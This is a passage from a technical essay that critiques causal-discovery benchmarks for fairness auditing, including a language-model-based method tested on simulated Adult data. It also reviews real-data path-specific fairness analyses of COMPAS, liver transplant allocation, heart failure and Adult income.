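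The SID of 1 counts an error in the effect of income on sex, not the missing path. The true effect is zero, but an analyst who adjusted only for education and hours could find that income still predicted sex and mistake this for an effect. The analyst gets the total effect of sex on income right, because nothing causes sex in either graph and men's and women's incomes can be compared directly. If the auditor restricted either distance to the effect of sex on income, both graphs would score 0, because these distances check total effects and a direct path can disappear without changing the total.

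In the Alzheimer's test by Nagesh and colleagues, the method that mostly left out the arrows involving sex had an average F1 of 0.69 and a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 9.4, compared with 0.59 and 17.8 for the worst-scoring language-model method.

Counting the directed paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome catches the missing arrow, but it doesn't distinguish right paths from wrong ones. One extra arrow between mediators may also add dozens of paths to the count. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) reports from 0 to 401 indirect paths on the real Adult records, depending on the method.

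### The Adult-based benchmark

Zanna and Sano built their later benchmark to test paths as well as arrows. It has 15 variables named after the Adult columns and 28 arrows. Age, sex, race, native country and the survey weight have no causes. The other variables have these:

- education: sex, race, native country
- years of education: education, age
- occupation: education, sex
- class of employer: education, race
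- marital status: age, sex
- relationship: marital status
- capital gain and capital loss: occupation
- weekly hours: occupation, sex
- income: every other variable except age and native country

They generated samples of 15,000 and 50,000 records. To make the data messier, they added random error to each numerical variable, with a tenth of that variable's spread, and replaced 5% of the labels in each categorical variable with wrong ones. A hidden variable U, standing for social privilege, raises years of education, capital gain, working hours and the chance of a high income. They repeated this with four random seeds, which changed the records but not the graph.

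The sensitive attributes are sex, race and age. Their paths to income are easiest to count by working backwards from income. Occupation has four paths to income, one direct and one each through capital gain, capital loss and hours. Education has seven, one direct, one through years of education, one through class of employer and four through occupation.

| Attribute | Direct paths | Indirect paths, by first step | Indirect total |
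|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | Education 7, occupation 4, marital status 2, hours 1 | 14 |
| Race | 1 | Education 7, class of employer 1 | 8 |
| Age | 0 | Marital status 2, years of education 1 | 3 |

The totals of 2 direct and 25 indirect paths match the published ones. Zanna and Sano write that most of the influence in this graph is mediated, with 0.93 indirect and 0.07 direct. Those figures are shares of the number of paths (25/27 and 2/27). Calculated from the effect sizes in the same paper, the direct share is 13% (0.623 out of 4.894).

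They also count "spurious" paths, meaning paths from a sensitive attribute that do not reach the outcome. The true graph has 25 of these. Every mediator has an arrow to income, so each spurious path is one of the 25 indirect paths with its last arrow removed. A correct graph must contain them, so a method shouldn't lose credit for finding them.

### What the seven methods found

Zanna and Sano compared their method with four statistical algorithms and two older methods that query a language model. One queries the model about every pair of variables, and the other is the breadth-first search that their method extends. The normalised distance below is the share of wrong entries in a table of all 225 ordered pairs.

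| Method | Arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normalised distance | F1 of a random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0.193 | 0.14 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0.473 | 0.203 | 0.16 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.260 | 0.13 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.283 | 0.17 |
| Language model, pairwise | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 0.470 | 0.253 | 0.19 |
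| Language model, breadth-first | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 0.456 | 0.305 | 0.19 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 0.585 | 0.109 | 0.10 |

The last column, which isn't in their paper, compares each recovered graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows, following a check in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026). Here 28 of the 210 possible arrows are true, so a random arrow is right 13% of the time. DAGMA did about as well as chance, and NOTEARS did clearly worse.

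Zanna and Sano's method has the best F1, 0.585, with about 13 of its 17 arrows correct. They also report that it leads on accuracy and on a distance ratio, but these are the same result in other forms. The accuracy is 0.585 / (2 − 0.585) = 0.413, and the ratio is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415. Their normalised distance of 0.109 is harder to explain, because four extra arrows and 15 missing ones make 19 errors, or 0.084 of the table.

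A second set of results covers the paths. The bias score is the total effect divided by the variance of income.

| Graph | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Paths that do not reach income | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 2 | 25 | 25 | 0.623 | 4.272 | 4.894 | 28.5 |
| PC | 0 | 1 | 51 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 1.3 |
| GES | 0 | 45 | 638 | about 0 | 2.892 | 6.293 | 14.0 |
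| NOTEARS | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAGMA | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, pairwise | 3 | 222 | 281 | 0.519 | 6.136 | 6.655 | 40.0 |
| Language model, breadth-first | 3 | 44 | 121 | 0.519 | 2.930 | 3.447 | 20.7 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.519 | 0.247 | 0.766 | 4.6 |

None of the four statistical algorithms found a direct path. All three language-model methods found the direct paths from sex and race, but the two older ones also reported a false direct path from age, so only Zanna and Sano's method found exactly the right two. However, it found only about 3 indirect paths, while the known graph has 25, and its bias score was less than a sixth of the true score. The breadth-first search produced the bias score closest to the true one, although its F1 was lower than that of three other methods.

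Zanna and Sano attribute the higher bias scores of the two older methods to over-attribution, including the false arrow from age. Their figures don't support blaming that arrow, because the direct effect is 0.519 with or without it. The difference in total effect therefore comes entirely from the indirect paths. Getting the same direct effect from graphs with 17, 64 and 69 arrows would also be surprising if the estimate adjusted for the mediators in each graph.

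The paper defines the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but in the GES row those two add up to 2.892 and the total is given as 6.293.

### Arrows that leave no trace in the data

The true graph gives income 12 direct causes. The published rule for generating income uses only five of them, plus the hidden variable. A person has a high income if all of these hold:

- sex = 0 and race = 0
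- capital gain + 500 × U > 4,000
- years of education + 0.5 × U ≥ 14
- weekly hours + U > 40

If the codes follow the order in which the paper lists the categories, 0 means male and white. The rule doesn't use education, occupation, class of employer, capital loss, marital status, relationship or the survey weight, so the seven arrows from these variables to income in the known graph have no effect in the simulation.

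A method that learned only from the data should therefore find at most 21 of the 28 arrows, a recall of 0.75. This limit is approximate because the added noise can create dependences that aren't in the rules. For example, if someone's recorded years of education are slightly wrong, their education category helps predict income, which it otherwise wouldn't. The best statistical algorithm, GES, had a recall of 0.58.

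The pairwise language model reached 0.813, or nearly 23 arrows. On average, at least one or two of those must be among the seven that have no effect. They counted as correct because the model's answers match the researchers' beliefs about what affects income.

Only 10 of the 25 indirect paths end in an arrow that the income rule uses. Zanna and Sano's leading example, sex → education → income, is not one of them, because the rule uses years of education, not the education category. Sex also has no effect on income through their other example, sex → education → occupation → income. A method could find both paths and score well on fairness paths without finding any way that sex affects income in the simulation.

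Two more arrows are redundant in the published rules. Education takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and only white men can have a 2. The rule for occupation assigns one occupation to each education level, so the condition on sex never changes the result. Likewise, class of employer depends only on race. If these arrows are also undetectable in the data, the maximum recall falls to 19 of 28, or 0.68.

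The match between education and occupation also makes the task harder for the statistical algorithms. Before noise is added, the two columns contain the same information under different labels, like the two education columns in the real Adult file, so only random errors in the labels distinguish education from occupation.

The hidden variable, U, also puts these four algorithms at a disadvantage because none of them allows for hidden causes. U links years of education, capital gain and hours, so an algorithm may reasonably connect those three and lose precision as a result. Zanna and Sano didn't test FCI, which does allow for hidden causes.

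The benchmark is easier than a real audit in one respect. Its true graph is the only member of its equivalence class, so PC could direct all 28 arrows if PC's assumptions held and it had unlimited data.

### The effect of sex in the simulation

The known rules determine the true effects of sex. Here, these are the effects of changing from woman (sex = 1) to man (sex = 0), leaving out the label noise.

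No woman in the simulation has a high income, because the rule requires sex = 0. If everyone were a man, about 31% would have one, because 75% of people are white, 75% of those come from the United States and so get the occupation with large capital gains, and about 55% of that group meet the other conditions. The total effect is therefore about 0.31.

For the direct effect, the income rule treats everyone as a man, but their education, occupation, capital gains and hours stay as they would be for a woman. Almost nobody then has enough capital gain, because anyone outside the one occupation with large gains needs a value of U more than three standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 740 people. The direct effect is about 0.001.

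For the indirect effect, people get a man's education, occupation, gains and hours, but the income rule still treats them as women. Nobody qualifies, so the effect is exactly zero.

The same pattern appears in Pearl's aspirin example, where the total effect comes entirely from an interaction. For the reverse change, from man to woman, the direct and indirect effects are each about −0.31. Neither direction gives values close to the published true values of 0.623 for the direct effect and 4.272 for the indirect effect.

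A total effect of 4.89 can't be a difference in the probability of a high income, because such a difference is at most 1. Adding up the effects of sex, race and age doesn't explain it either, since that sum is at most 3. The paper describes its method for computing effects only as "structural equations or interventional estimators".

Dividing the total by the variance of income makes it harder to interpret. Zanna and Sano describe the bias score as the attributes' contribution to the variance in the outcome, but a share of variance can't be 28.5. The score also depends on how the analyst codes income. Coding a high income as 100 instead of 1 would make the effect 100 times as large and the variance 10,000 times as large, so the bias score would fall to 0.285.

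The tiny direct effect also makes the path results weaker evidence against PC and GES, which missed the direct arrows. In the clean data, nearly everyone who meets the conditions on capital gain, education and hours is already a white man. The conditions on sex and race therefore exclude hardly anybody else, and the records contain almost no evidence of those arrows.

The paper's appendix contains a second version of the income equation, with the same thresholds but without sex and race. Under the published rules, the two versions would produce different incomes for fewer than one person in 1,000, so the data could hardly show which one was used. If Zanna and Sano used the second version, the simulation has no direct effect of sex or race, and the two direct paths that their method found are false positives. The language-model methods found these paths because the language model rated them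 plausible.

### Settings chosen with the answer in hand

Zanna and Sano ran their method 200 times on each dataset with different settings, using the F1 score against the true graph to guide the search, and reported the best configuration. They tried five settings each for NOTEARS and DAGMA, and didn't describe a search for the other four methods.

Nobody auditing real data could do this, because computing F1 requires the true graph. The search also inflates the score, because a language model's answers vary from run to run, and the best of 200 runs would beat the average run even if the settings made no difference. The score of 0.585 is therefore closer to an upper limit for the method than to what an auditor should expect.

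The tuning also favoured arrows over paths, because recovering the indirect paths from sex does not raise F1 any more than recovering the same number of arrows elsewhere.

### Simulated data that give away the answer

A simulation can also be too easy for some methods, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, demonstrated. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It inherits variance from its causes and adds some of its own, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. If A causes B with weight w:

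Var(B) = w² × Var(A) + Var(noise)

Varsortability is the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting half. At 0.5, variance is no better than chance for guessing the causal order. In simulations that followed common practice, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

To test how much an algorithm can gain from the variances alone, they wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it and drops weak predictors. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and a similar algorithm called GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. In a real dataset on proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and neither kind of algorithm did consistently better.

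The Adult-based benchmark seems to have the opposite bias. Under its published rules, income has a variance of about 0.17, lower than that of any of its 12 listed causes, while the survey weight has a variance of 400 million. An algorithm like NOTEARS, which minimises squared error, tends to point arrows towards variables with high variance, and so away from income. That would explain why NOTEARS scored below a random graph and found no path to income. This applies only if Zanna and Sano didn't standardise the data first. They don't say whether they did, although Reisach and colleagues had urged researchers to report this.

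*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a second pattern, which standardising doesn't remove. In simulated data, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain also tends to grow along the causal order. The paper recommends that benchmarks include, as a baseline, a method that exploits only this pattern. Real systems needn't behave this way. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two with known causes, a river network and a laboratory apparatus, that showed opposite extremes of these patterns.

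Even the shape of a graph can reveal its causal order. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls two variables relatives if one affects the other or they share a cause. A variable has at least as many relatives as each of its causes does, and it usually has more in random graphs with roughly one to five arrows per variable, the range that many simulations use. An algorithm can then estimate the causal order by counting how many other variables each one is correlated with.

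The Adult-based graph has 1.9 arrows per variable. In 22 of its 28 arrows, the effect has more relatives than the cause, and in the other six they have the same number. This gives a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The real-world graphs that Reisach and colleagues examined scored from 0.5 to 0.96, so 0.89 isn't unrealistic, but a benchmark should still report how well counting relatives does on its own.

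Even an uninformative graph can get a respectable F1. A graph with all 105 arrows consistent with the true causal order of the 15 variables would have a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.42, which is higher than PC's. Its SID would be a perfect 0. It would also have a direct arrow from each of the three sensitive attributes to income.

### What a better test would score

A fairness benchmark should start with effects computed from the simulation's own equations. Researchers would change each attribute in the equations, record the total, direct and indirect effects in both directions, and check that every arrow in the known graph has an effect. They could then estimate the same effects from each recovered graph. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) uses data to measure how far apart two graphs' predicted effects are, so a trivial error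 counts less than a large one. But like SID, it compares total effects, and would need to be adapted to measure effects along separate paths.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares effects by type in heart-failure data. The estimated direct effect was −6.88% with the reference graph and +3.17% with a graph learned by FCI, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. A test should therefore score the verdict along with its uncertainty. Nagesh and colleagues did this by resampling their data 1,000 times and calling an effect positive or negative only if the 95% interval excluded zero.

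The correct answer should also vary across datasets. In the Adult-based benchmark, sex and race have direct arrows to income in every dataset, so a method that always reported direct discrimination by sex and race would score perfectly on those two paths. The researchers could generate half the datasets without these arrows and keep the variable names the same. This matters most for testing language models, which may rely on the names. A method that did so would report discrimination equally often in both halves.

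A benchmark that counts paths should check each recovered path against the known graph. Path precision would be the share of recovered paths that are real, and path recall the share of real paths that are recovered, counting only those that carry an effect. Based on the published figures, at most 25 of the pairwise model's 222 indirect paths can be correct, so its path precision is at most about 11%.

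Researchers should choose settings on one group of graphs and report results on another. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a general benchmark of 1,200 simulated systems, half of them unpublished and reserved for later tests. It includes a control that randomly orders the variables before running regressions. No method performed best on every kind of system, and good results on purely synthetic systems didn't reliably carry over to those modelled on real processes or scientific formulas. By comparison, Zanna and Sano's four Adult-based datasets all come from a single graph.

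## What happens on real data, where the true graph is unknown

Researchers can't compare a graph learned from real records with the true graph. They can run several discovery methods on the same records and check whether the fairness conclusion stays the same. If it changes, at least one of the graphs is wrong. Methods that agree may still share a mistake, because they use the same records and often the same independence tests.

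### Race and reoffending in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the Broward County data mentioned earlier, which include defendants' scores and criminal histories, and whether they reoffended. The score and reoffending are separate outcomes. A biased score is a fault in the tool, while an effect of race on reoffending would have to come from defendants' lives or from the way police record crime.

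Binkytė and colleagues studied violent reoffending, using race (white or non-white), sex, age and prior offences. They ran PC, FCI, GES and the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN). Other researchers had adapted SBCN to study discrimination. Each of its nodes is a single value, such as "under 25", and an arrow runs from one value to another if the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely. When a method left edges undirected, Binkytė and colleagues tried every permitted direction and reported the range of effects.

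The total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, where a positive number means that non-white defendants did worse. The highest value is the raw gap between the groups, and it appears when the arrows run from race to age and from race to sex, because nothing then confounds the comparison. The lowest value appears when age and sex are both confounders, which only the FCI graph allowed. In the PC and GES graphs, pointing both arrows at race would create a new collider, which would put the graph outside its equivalence class.

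The methods also disagreed about whether there is a direct arrow from race to reoffending. PC and FCI found one, but GES and SBCN didn't. Binkytė and colleagues treat a direct effect as always discriminatory, so for them the choice of method alone determines whether the analysis finds direct discrimination.

They define indirect discrimination as the effect through proxies, in this case age and sex. They count a path through prior offences as explained, even if it also runs through a proxy. In the PC graph, indirect discrimination was 0.096 with both age and sex as mediators. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to −0.064, which would mean discrimination in favour of non-white defendants.

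An invented example shows how one arrow can do this. Suppose that 60% of non-white defendants and 40% of white defendants are young, and that the reoffending rate is 30 percentage points higher for young people. Suppose also that women make up 25% of non-white defendants and 20% of white defendants, and that their reoffending rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's.

1. If race affects both age and sex, the path through age carries 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the path through sex carries 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.01. Indirect discrimination is 0.05.
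2. If the arrow between race and age is reversed, age becomes a confounder. The analyst now compares defendants of the same age, and the 0.06 counts as spurious association.
3. Only the path through sex is left, so indirect discrimination is −0.01.

The data are the same throughout. Binkytė and colleagues call their result a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes sign when the analyst holds another variable fixed.

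However, moving age's contribution into the spurious part can't fully explain the published figures. That move would also lower the total effect, which never varied by more than 0.075 between graphs, whereas indirect discrimination fell by 0.160. The rest of that fall must come from dividing the total differently among the direct, indirect and explained parts, or from estimation error.

A more basic objection to both figures is that they come from graphs with an arrow from race to sex. A defendant's race doesn't determine their sex or age. If the three are associated in this file, the reasons are probably who gets arrested and the makeup of the local population. An analyst who had ruled out arrows from race to age and sex would not have computed either the 0.096 or the −0.064. With age and sex treated as confounders, no path contains a proxy, so indirect discrimination is zero, though the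 disagreement about the direct arrow would remain.

### The COMPAS score

ProPublica complained about the score. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk.

Maasch and colleagues applied LD3, their method for finding only the direct causes of an outcome, to data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They compared it with PC and with LDECC, another local method, at three significance levels. All three methods found a direct arrow from race to the score at every level.

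The methods differed in the other causes they found. The tool's developer says the score takes account of criminal history and juvenile delinquency, so the researchers had part of the true answer to check against. LD3 listed juvenile delinquency as a cause at every significance level, while PC and LDECC never did.

When the outcome was actual reoffending over two years instead of the score, LD3 found no significant direct effect of race at any level (p-values of 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77). With PC and LDECC, the effect was highly significant in some runs and far from significant in others. The LD3 results suggest that the score differs by race in a way that reoffending does not. That would be serious, but a non-significant effect may not be zero, and comparing two p-values doesn't show that the effects differ.

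Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, reached a very different conclusion about the same score. They ran FCI and then ruled out some arrows using background knowledge, such as those between race, sex and age. Their final graph has no directed path from race to the score, whether direct or through prior offences. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5 out of 10, and they attribute the entire gap to spurious association, with an interval of 23 to 28 percentage points. By this graph, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

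The two teams prepared the data differently. Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, splitting age at 30 and prior offences at two, and compared African-American defendants with everyone else. They also allowed for hidden common causes wherever the FCI graph left that possibility open, so the absence of a path from race may partly reflect that choice. LD3 requires data that include every direct cause of the outcome. The public COMPAS data don't, because they omit most of the questionnaire answers used to calculate the score.

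Race isn't one of the questions, so it can't have a direct arrow into the formula. The association that LD3 reports as direct must come from something unrecorded. If race affects defendants' answers, for example about their friends or their housing, those answers are unmeasured mediators and the effect is indirect. If a factor such as family background affects both the answers and how a person is classified by race, the association is spurious. A direct arrow in LD3's output is consistent with both explanations, and each would lead to a different complaint against the tool.

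Rho and colleagues' intervals for age and sex were too wide to support many conclusions. The interval for the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score ran from −0.235 to 0.001. The interval for the indirect effect of being male ran from −0.058 to 0.174.

### Sex and liver transplants

American patients who need a liver join a national waiting list, which ranks them by published criteria such as medical urgency, compatibility and location. Maasch and colleagues used LD3 to test whether sex directly affected who received a liver among 21,101 adults from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022.

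This is a better test of causal discovery than most real datasets, because the allocation policy reveals some of the true causes. In every setting, LD3 found the patient's initial MELD score (a measure of how urgently they need a transplant), age, region and whether they had an active exception to the normal rules. PC and LDECC missed several of these factors in most settings, and sometimes found no causes other than sex. As mentioned earlier, PC also drew impossible arrows into sex. LDECC drew arrows from the transplant to factors that came before it. PC took at least 2,295 times as long as LD3.

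All three methods still found a direct effect of sex, and with LD3 the effect was significant in both periods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the PC and LDECC graphs omitted known causes, and a method that misses causes will tend to find a direct effect whether or not there is one. All three methods also used the same independence test on the same records.

LD3's version of the finding is more credible because it held the main policy criteria fixed, along with weight and diagnosis. But a direct effect of sex needn't mean that anyone preferred men. Maasch and colleagues cite earlier research linking women's lower access to transplants to height and underestimated kidney disease. If the MELD score understates how ill women are, then a woman is more ill than a man with the same score, and a policy that treats them alike will disadvantage her. The graph would show this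 as an arrow from sex to the transplant, because her true condition isn't recorded. The remedy would be a better score, which the United Network for Organ Sharing, the manager of the list, could adopt without evidence that any doctor was biased.

LD3 also listed ethnicity, education and method of payment among the direct causes of receiving a liver. None of these is a medical criterion. The researchers say these findings may warrant further investigation. That seems right, since the same method recovered the criteria known to matter.

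### A heart-failure graph drawn by an expert

When no published rule exists, researchers can ask an expert to draw the reference graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* did this for 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. The expert's graph links 27 pairs of variables. The audit counted how many of those links each algorithm found, ignoring the direction of the arrows:

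| Method | Correct links | Extra links | Missed links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | 7 | 4 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| ICA-LiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM) | 10 | 3 | 17 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

A graph with no edges would have 27 errors by this count, and the algorithms' graphs had between 20 and 24. So with 299 records, the algorithms could not detect most of what the expert believed about heart failure.

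In the audit, switching from the expert's graph to the FCI graph changed the direct effect of gender on death from −6.88% to +3.17% and the indirect effect from −4.48% to +5.03%. Neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. With the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both effects were above 39 percentage points, about four times as large as these shifts, so the data can't show that the choice of graph reversed an effect.

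With the FCI graph, the standard deviations were below 10 points, because the graph had only one mediator and the analysis had much less to estimate. This doesn't make the estimates more trustworthy, since a wrong graph can easily give more precise estimates than a correct one.

The reclassification of variables is a firmer result, because it doesn't depend on the size of any effect. Only ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs. Its contribution fell from 3.59% to 2.41%. Every other covariate changed from a mediator to a confounder, so its contribution moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one. An auditor who objects to indirect effects but not to spurious ones would therefore examine many variables under one graph and only ejection fraction under the other.

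Background knowledge supports labelling many of these variables as mediators. A patient's blood pressure or serum creatinine can't cause their gender. If men and women in the hospital differ in these measurements, either gender affects them or the hospital admitted different kinds of men and women.

The expert's graph also has problems. One person drew it, with help from the medical literature, after the data had been collected. It contains cycles. For instance, kidney disease makes heart failure worse, and a weak heart damages the kidneys. Both claims are medically correct, and over time they form a sequence in which this month's kidney function affects next month's heart function. But the dataset has only one record per patient, so it can't show the sequence. None of the four algorithms can return a cycle, and the usual formulas for direct and indirect effects assume there isn't one. If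 two variables cause each other, there is no order in which to compute their values after a change of gender.

At least one link also seems to point the wrong way. The expert says that poor follow-up raises the risk of death, which is reasonable as a claim about care. But the follow-up variable in this dataset is how long a patient was monitored, and monitoring stops when the patient dies, so short follow-up is largely a result of death. An algorithm that linked the two variables would get credit for agreeing with the expert, even though the link in the data has a different cause.

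A reference graph like this can show that an algorithm's graph differs from an expert's and that the difference changes which variables an audit identifies as sources of unfairness, but not which graph is right. If a second expert drew the graph independently, comparing the two experts' versions would at least show how much of it is common medical knowledge and how much is one person's judgement.

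### Sex and income in the Adult data

The Adult dataset has neither a published rule nor an agreed expert graph. Binkytė and colleagues ran the same four methods on 32,561 of its records, using the seven variables they had put in time order. Only SBCN found a direct arrow from sex to income. With the other three, the direct effect was zero.

The total effect was positive in every case, meaning women did worse. With GES it was 0.196 if sex affects age, which is close to the raw gap in the data. It was 0.157 if age affects sex, which is the gap between men and women of the same age.

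Indirect discrimination varied much more. Binkytė and colleagues treated age and marital status as proxies and education as an explaining variable. The PC and FCI graphs were identical, and with them indirect discrimination was 0.184 if sex affects age and −0.003 if age affects sex. The researchers suggest that motherhood may explain the change, since young married women often earn little while older married women have more time for their careers. That may well be true of the labour market, but the 0.184 estimate assumes that sex affects age, which it does not.

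The impossible arrow also explains less of the change than one might expect. By the GES figures, adjusting for age lowers the total effect by only about 0.04, but indirect discrimination fell by 0.187. To see where the rest went, it helps to put the methods side by side with age as a confounder in all of them:

| Graph | Through marital status (unfair) | Through education (explained) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
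| PC and FCI | −0.003 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| GES | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |

All the methods attribute almost the same total share of the income gap to paths through education and marital status, but the study classifies that share differently depending on the graph. The PC and FCI graphs have an arrow from education to marital status, which creates the path sex → education → marital status → income, and the study counts any path through education as explained. The GES graph has only sex → marital status → income, which the study counts as unfair. An auditor using the GES graph would therefore report about 12 percentage points of indirect discrimination, while one using the PC or FCI graph would report none.

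The GES version is easier to believe on this point. Binkytė and colleagues estimate the effect through sex → education → income at only 0.016, so most of the 0.132 would have to run through education and then marital status. The men in the file would then be married far more often than the women mainly because of their schooling. A much better explanation is which people the survey included, as the *PLUTO* figures suggested, and in that case the arrow from sex to marital status isn't causal and neither label is right.

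Estimation error probably also accounts for some of the differences between graphs. In the GES graph with age as a confounder, the path through marital status is the only one from sex to income, so the indirect effect should equal the total effect, but the published figures are 0.119 for the indirect effect and 0.157 for the total. Differences of a few hundredths between graphs are therefore not worth interpreting.

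### Three runs of PC

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) had already used PC on the Adult data, with the same software and significance level as Binkytė and colleagues. It found a direct effect of 0.025 and an indirect effect through marital status of 0.175. Its threshold for discrimination was 0.05, so it reported indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination. On a second dataset, it found direct discrimination, with an effect of 0.220, but no indirect discrimination, with an effect of 0.001.

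In October 2026, *Causal Humility* reported a third run on Adult, alongside GES and FCI:

| Method | Sex to income | Race to income |
|---|---|---|
| PC, 2016 study | Direct effect of 0.025, indirect effect of 0.175 | Not part of the reported test |
| PC, Binkytė and colleagues | No direct arrow, indirect paths | Race not included |
| PC, October 2026 | Direct arrow and several indirect paths | No finding singled out |
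| GES, October 2026 | Direct arrow | No directed path |
| FCI, October 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The indirect paths PC found in 2026 ran through marital status, relationship, class of employer and weekly hours. FCI also left age unresolved, and its only fully directed path from the attributes under study went from marital status to income.

The two later PC runs can't both be right about the direct arrow. The 2026 run included nearly all the variables that Binkytė and colleagues used, with education measured in years. If some combination of those variables makes sex and income independent, as the earlier run implied, the 2026 run should in principle have found that combination and deleted the arrow. The two runs must have differed in their tests, how they coded the variables or the number of records. A small direct effect, like the 0.025 from 2016, would fit this pattern, because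 some tests would detect it and others would miss it.

For race, the GES graph supports only the claim that no such pathway "was identified under this specification", to quote *Causal Humility*. It doesn't support the claim that race has no effect on income.

GES could drop race but keep sex for a purely technical reason, which is that its complexity penalty is heavier for race, with its five categories in Adult. If GES treated the variables as categories and education was already a cause of income, adding race would raise the number of income rates to estimate from 16 to 80. The log-likelihood would have to rise by about 345 to justify adding race, compared with 86 for sex. An effect of race could also be missing because it runs through something the survey didn't record, or because two effects cancel.

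FCI left so much unresolved partly because it allows for hidden common causes. PC's more definite answers depend on there being none, which is almost certainly false for a dataset that omits family background.

### What Adult can show about income

The Adult file lacks many things that affect pay. *Causal Humility* lists discrimination itself, the division of the labour market into better and worse jobs, inherited wealth, and unequal access to education and occupations. The file also lacks field of study, years of experience, number of children and the employer's name.

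The outcome is also a poor measure of income, because the label records only whether a person passed a threshold that few women or Black people reached in 1994. The threshold, $50,000, was at the 88th percentile among Black people and at almost the same percentile among women. A penalty of $7,200, as in the worked example, changes the label of a woman who earns $46,000 but not that of a woman who earns $20,000, even though the second woman loses a larger share of her pay. A path effect computed from Adult is therefore an effect on reaching the upper part of the income distribution, and it could be much larger or smaller at another threshold.

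Ding and colleagues tested how the income threshold affects fairness methods by rebuilding the dataset from the original survey with exact incomes. Making a model select each group at the same rate reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than at $50,000. At the higher threshold, a standard model correctly classifies about 85% of people overall, but 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, because predicting a low income for nearly all of them is usually correct.

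To replace Adult, they built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger annual census survey. The income dataset for 2018 has 1,664,500 records and ten features, and there are versions for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. Other researchers have since used these data alongside the old ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on the reliability of machine learning, tests on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset because they are the field's de facto benchmarks. It adds three of the new census tasks because the old datasets have known problems.

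The larger sample would help GES detect weaker effects. Its penalty per parameter grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, from 5.4 to about 7.2, while the evidence for a real effect grows in proportion to the number of records. GES could therefore add an arrow with about one twenty-sixth of the improvement in fit per record that it needs in Adult, so a missing arrow would be better evidence that any effect is small. However, more records wouldn't resolve undirected edges or supply the missing variables.

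Unlike Adult, the new data has a separate dataset for each state, so an analyst could run the same method in all 50 states and see whether the arrow from sex to income appears in most of them. Some variation would be real, since labour markets differ. Ding and colleagues found that one fairness method cut the gap between groups by ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others, while results for the whole country were stable from 2014 to 2018. They hadn't yet tried causal methods on the new data.

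The new income data keep some of Adult's weaknesses. The main version uses the same $50,000 threshold so that researchers can substitute it for Adult, but because of inflation, $50,000 in 1994 bought about as much as $85,000 did in 2018. About 37% of people in the new data are above the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult. Comparing path effects between the two datasets would therefore mix the effects of changes in society with those of a lower real threshold. Ding and colleagues also offer other thresholds, which would let an analyst check whether a path matters at $25,000 as well as at $50,000.

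The new income data also include only people who worked, so the selection problem remains. But another of the new datasets covers 3.2 million people aged 16 to 90 and records whether each had a job. An analyst could use it to study how sex, age and marriage affect who works at all, which can't be studied in Adult because its extraction rules exclude people who didn't work. That might settle whether the arrow from sex to marital status, on which many of the Adult results depend, is only an artifact of selection.

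Ding and colleagues say they built these datasets to study fairness methods, not to measure inequality, which social scientists study with the same surveys and much more care about what the variables mean. The results from Adult are likewise weak evidence about why American women earned less than men in 1994, though they are good evidence about how discovery methods behave on messy records.

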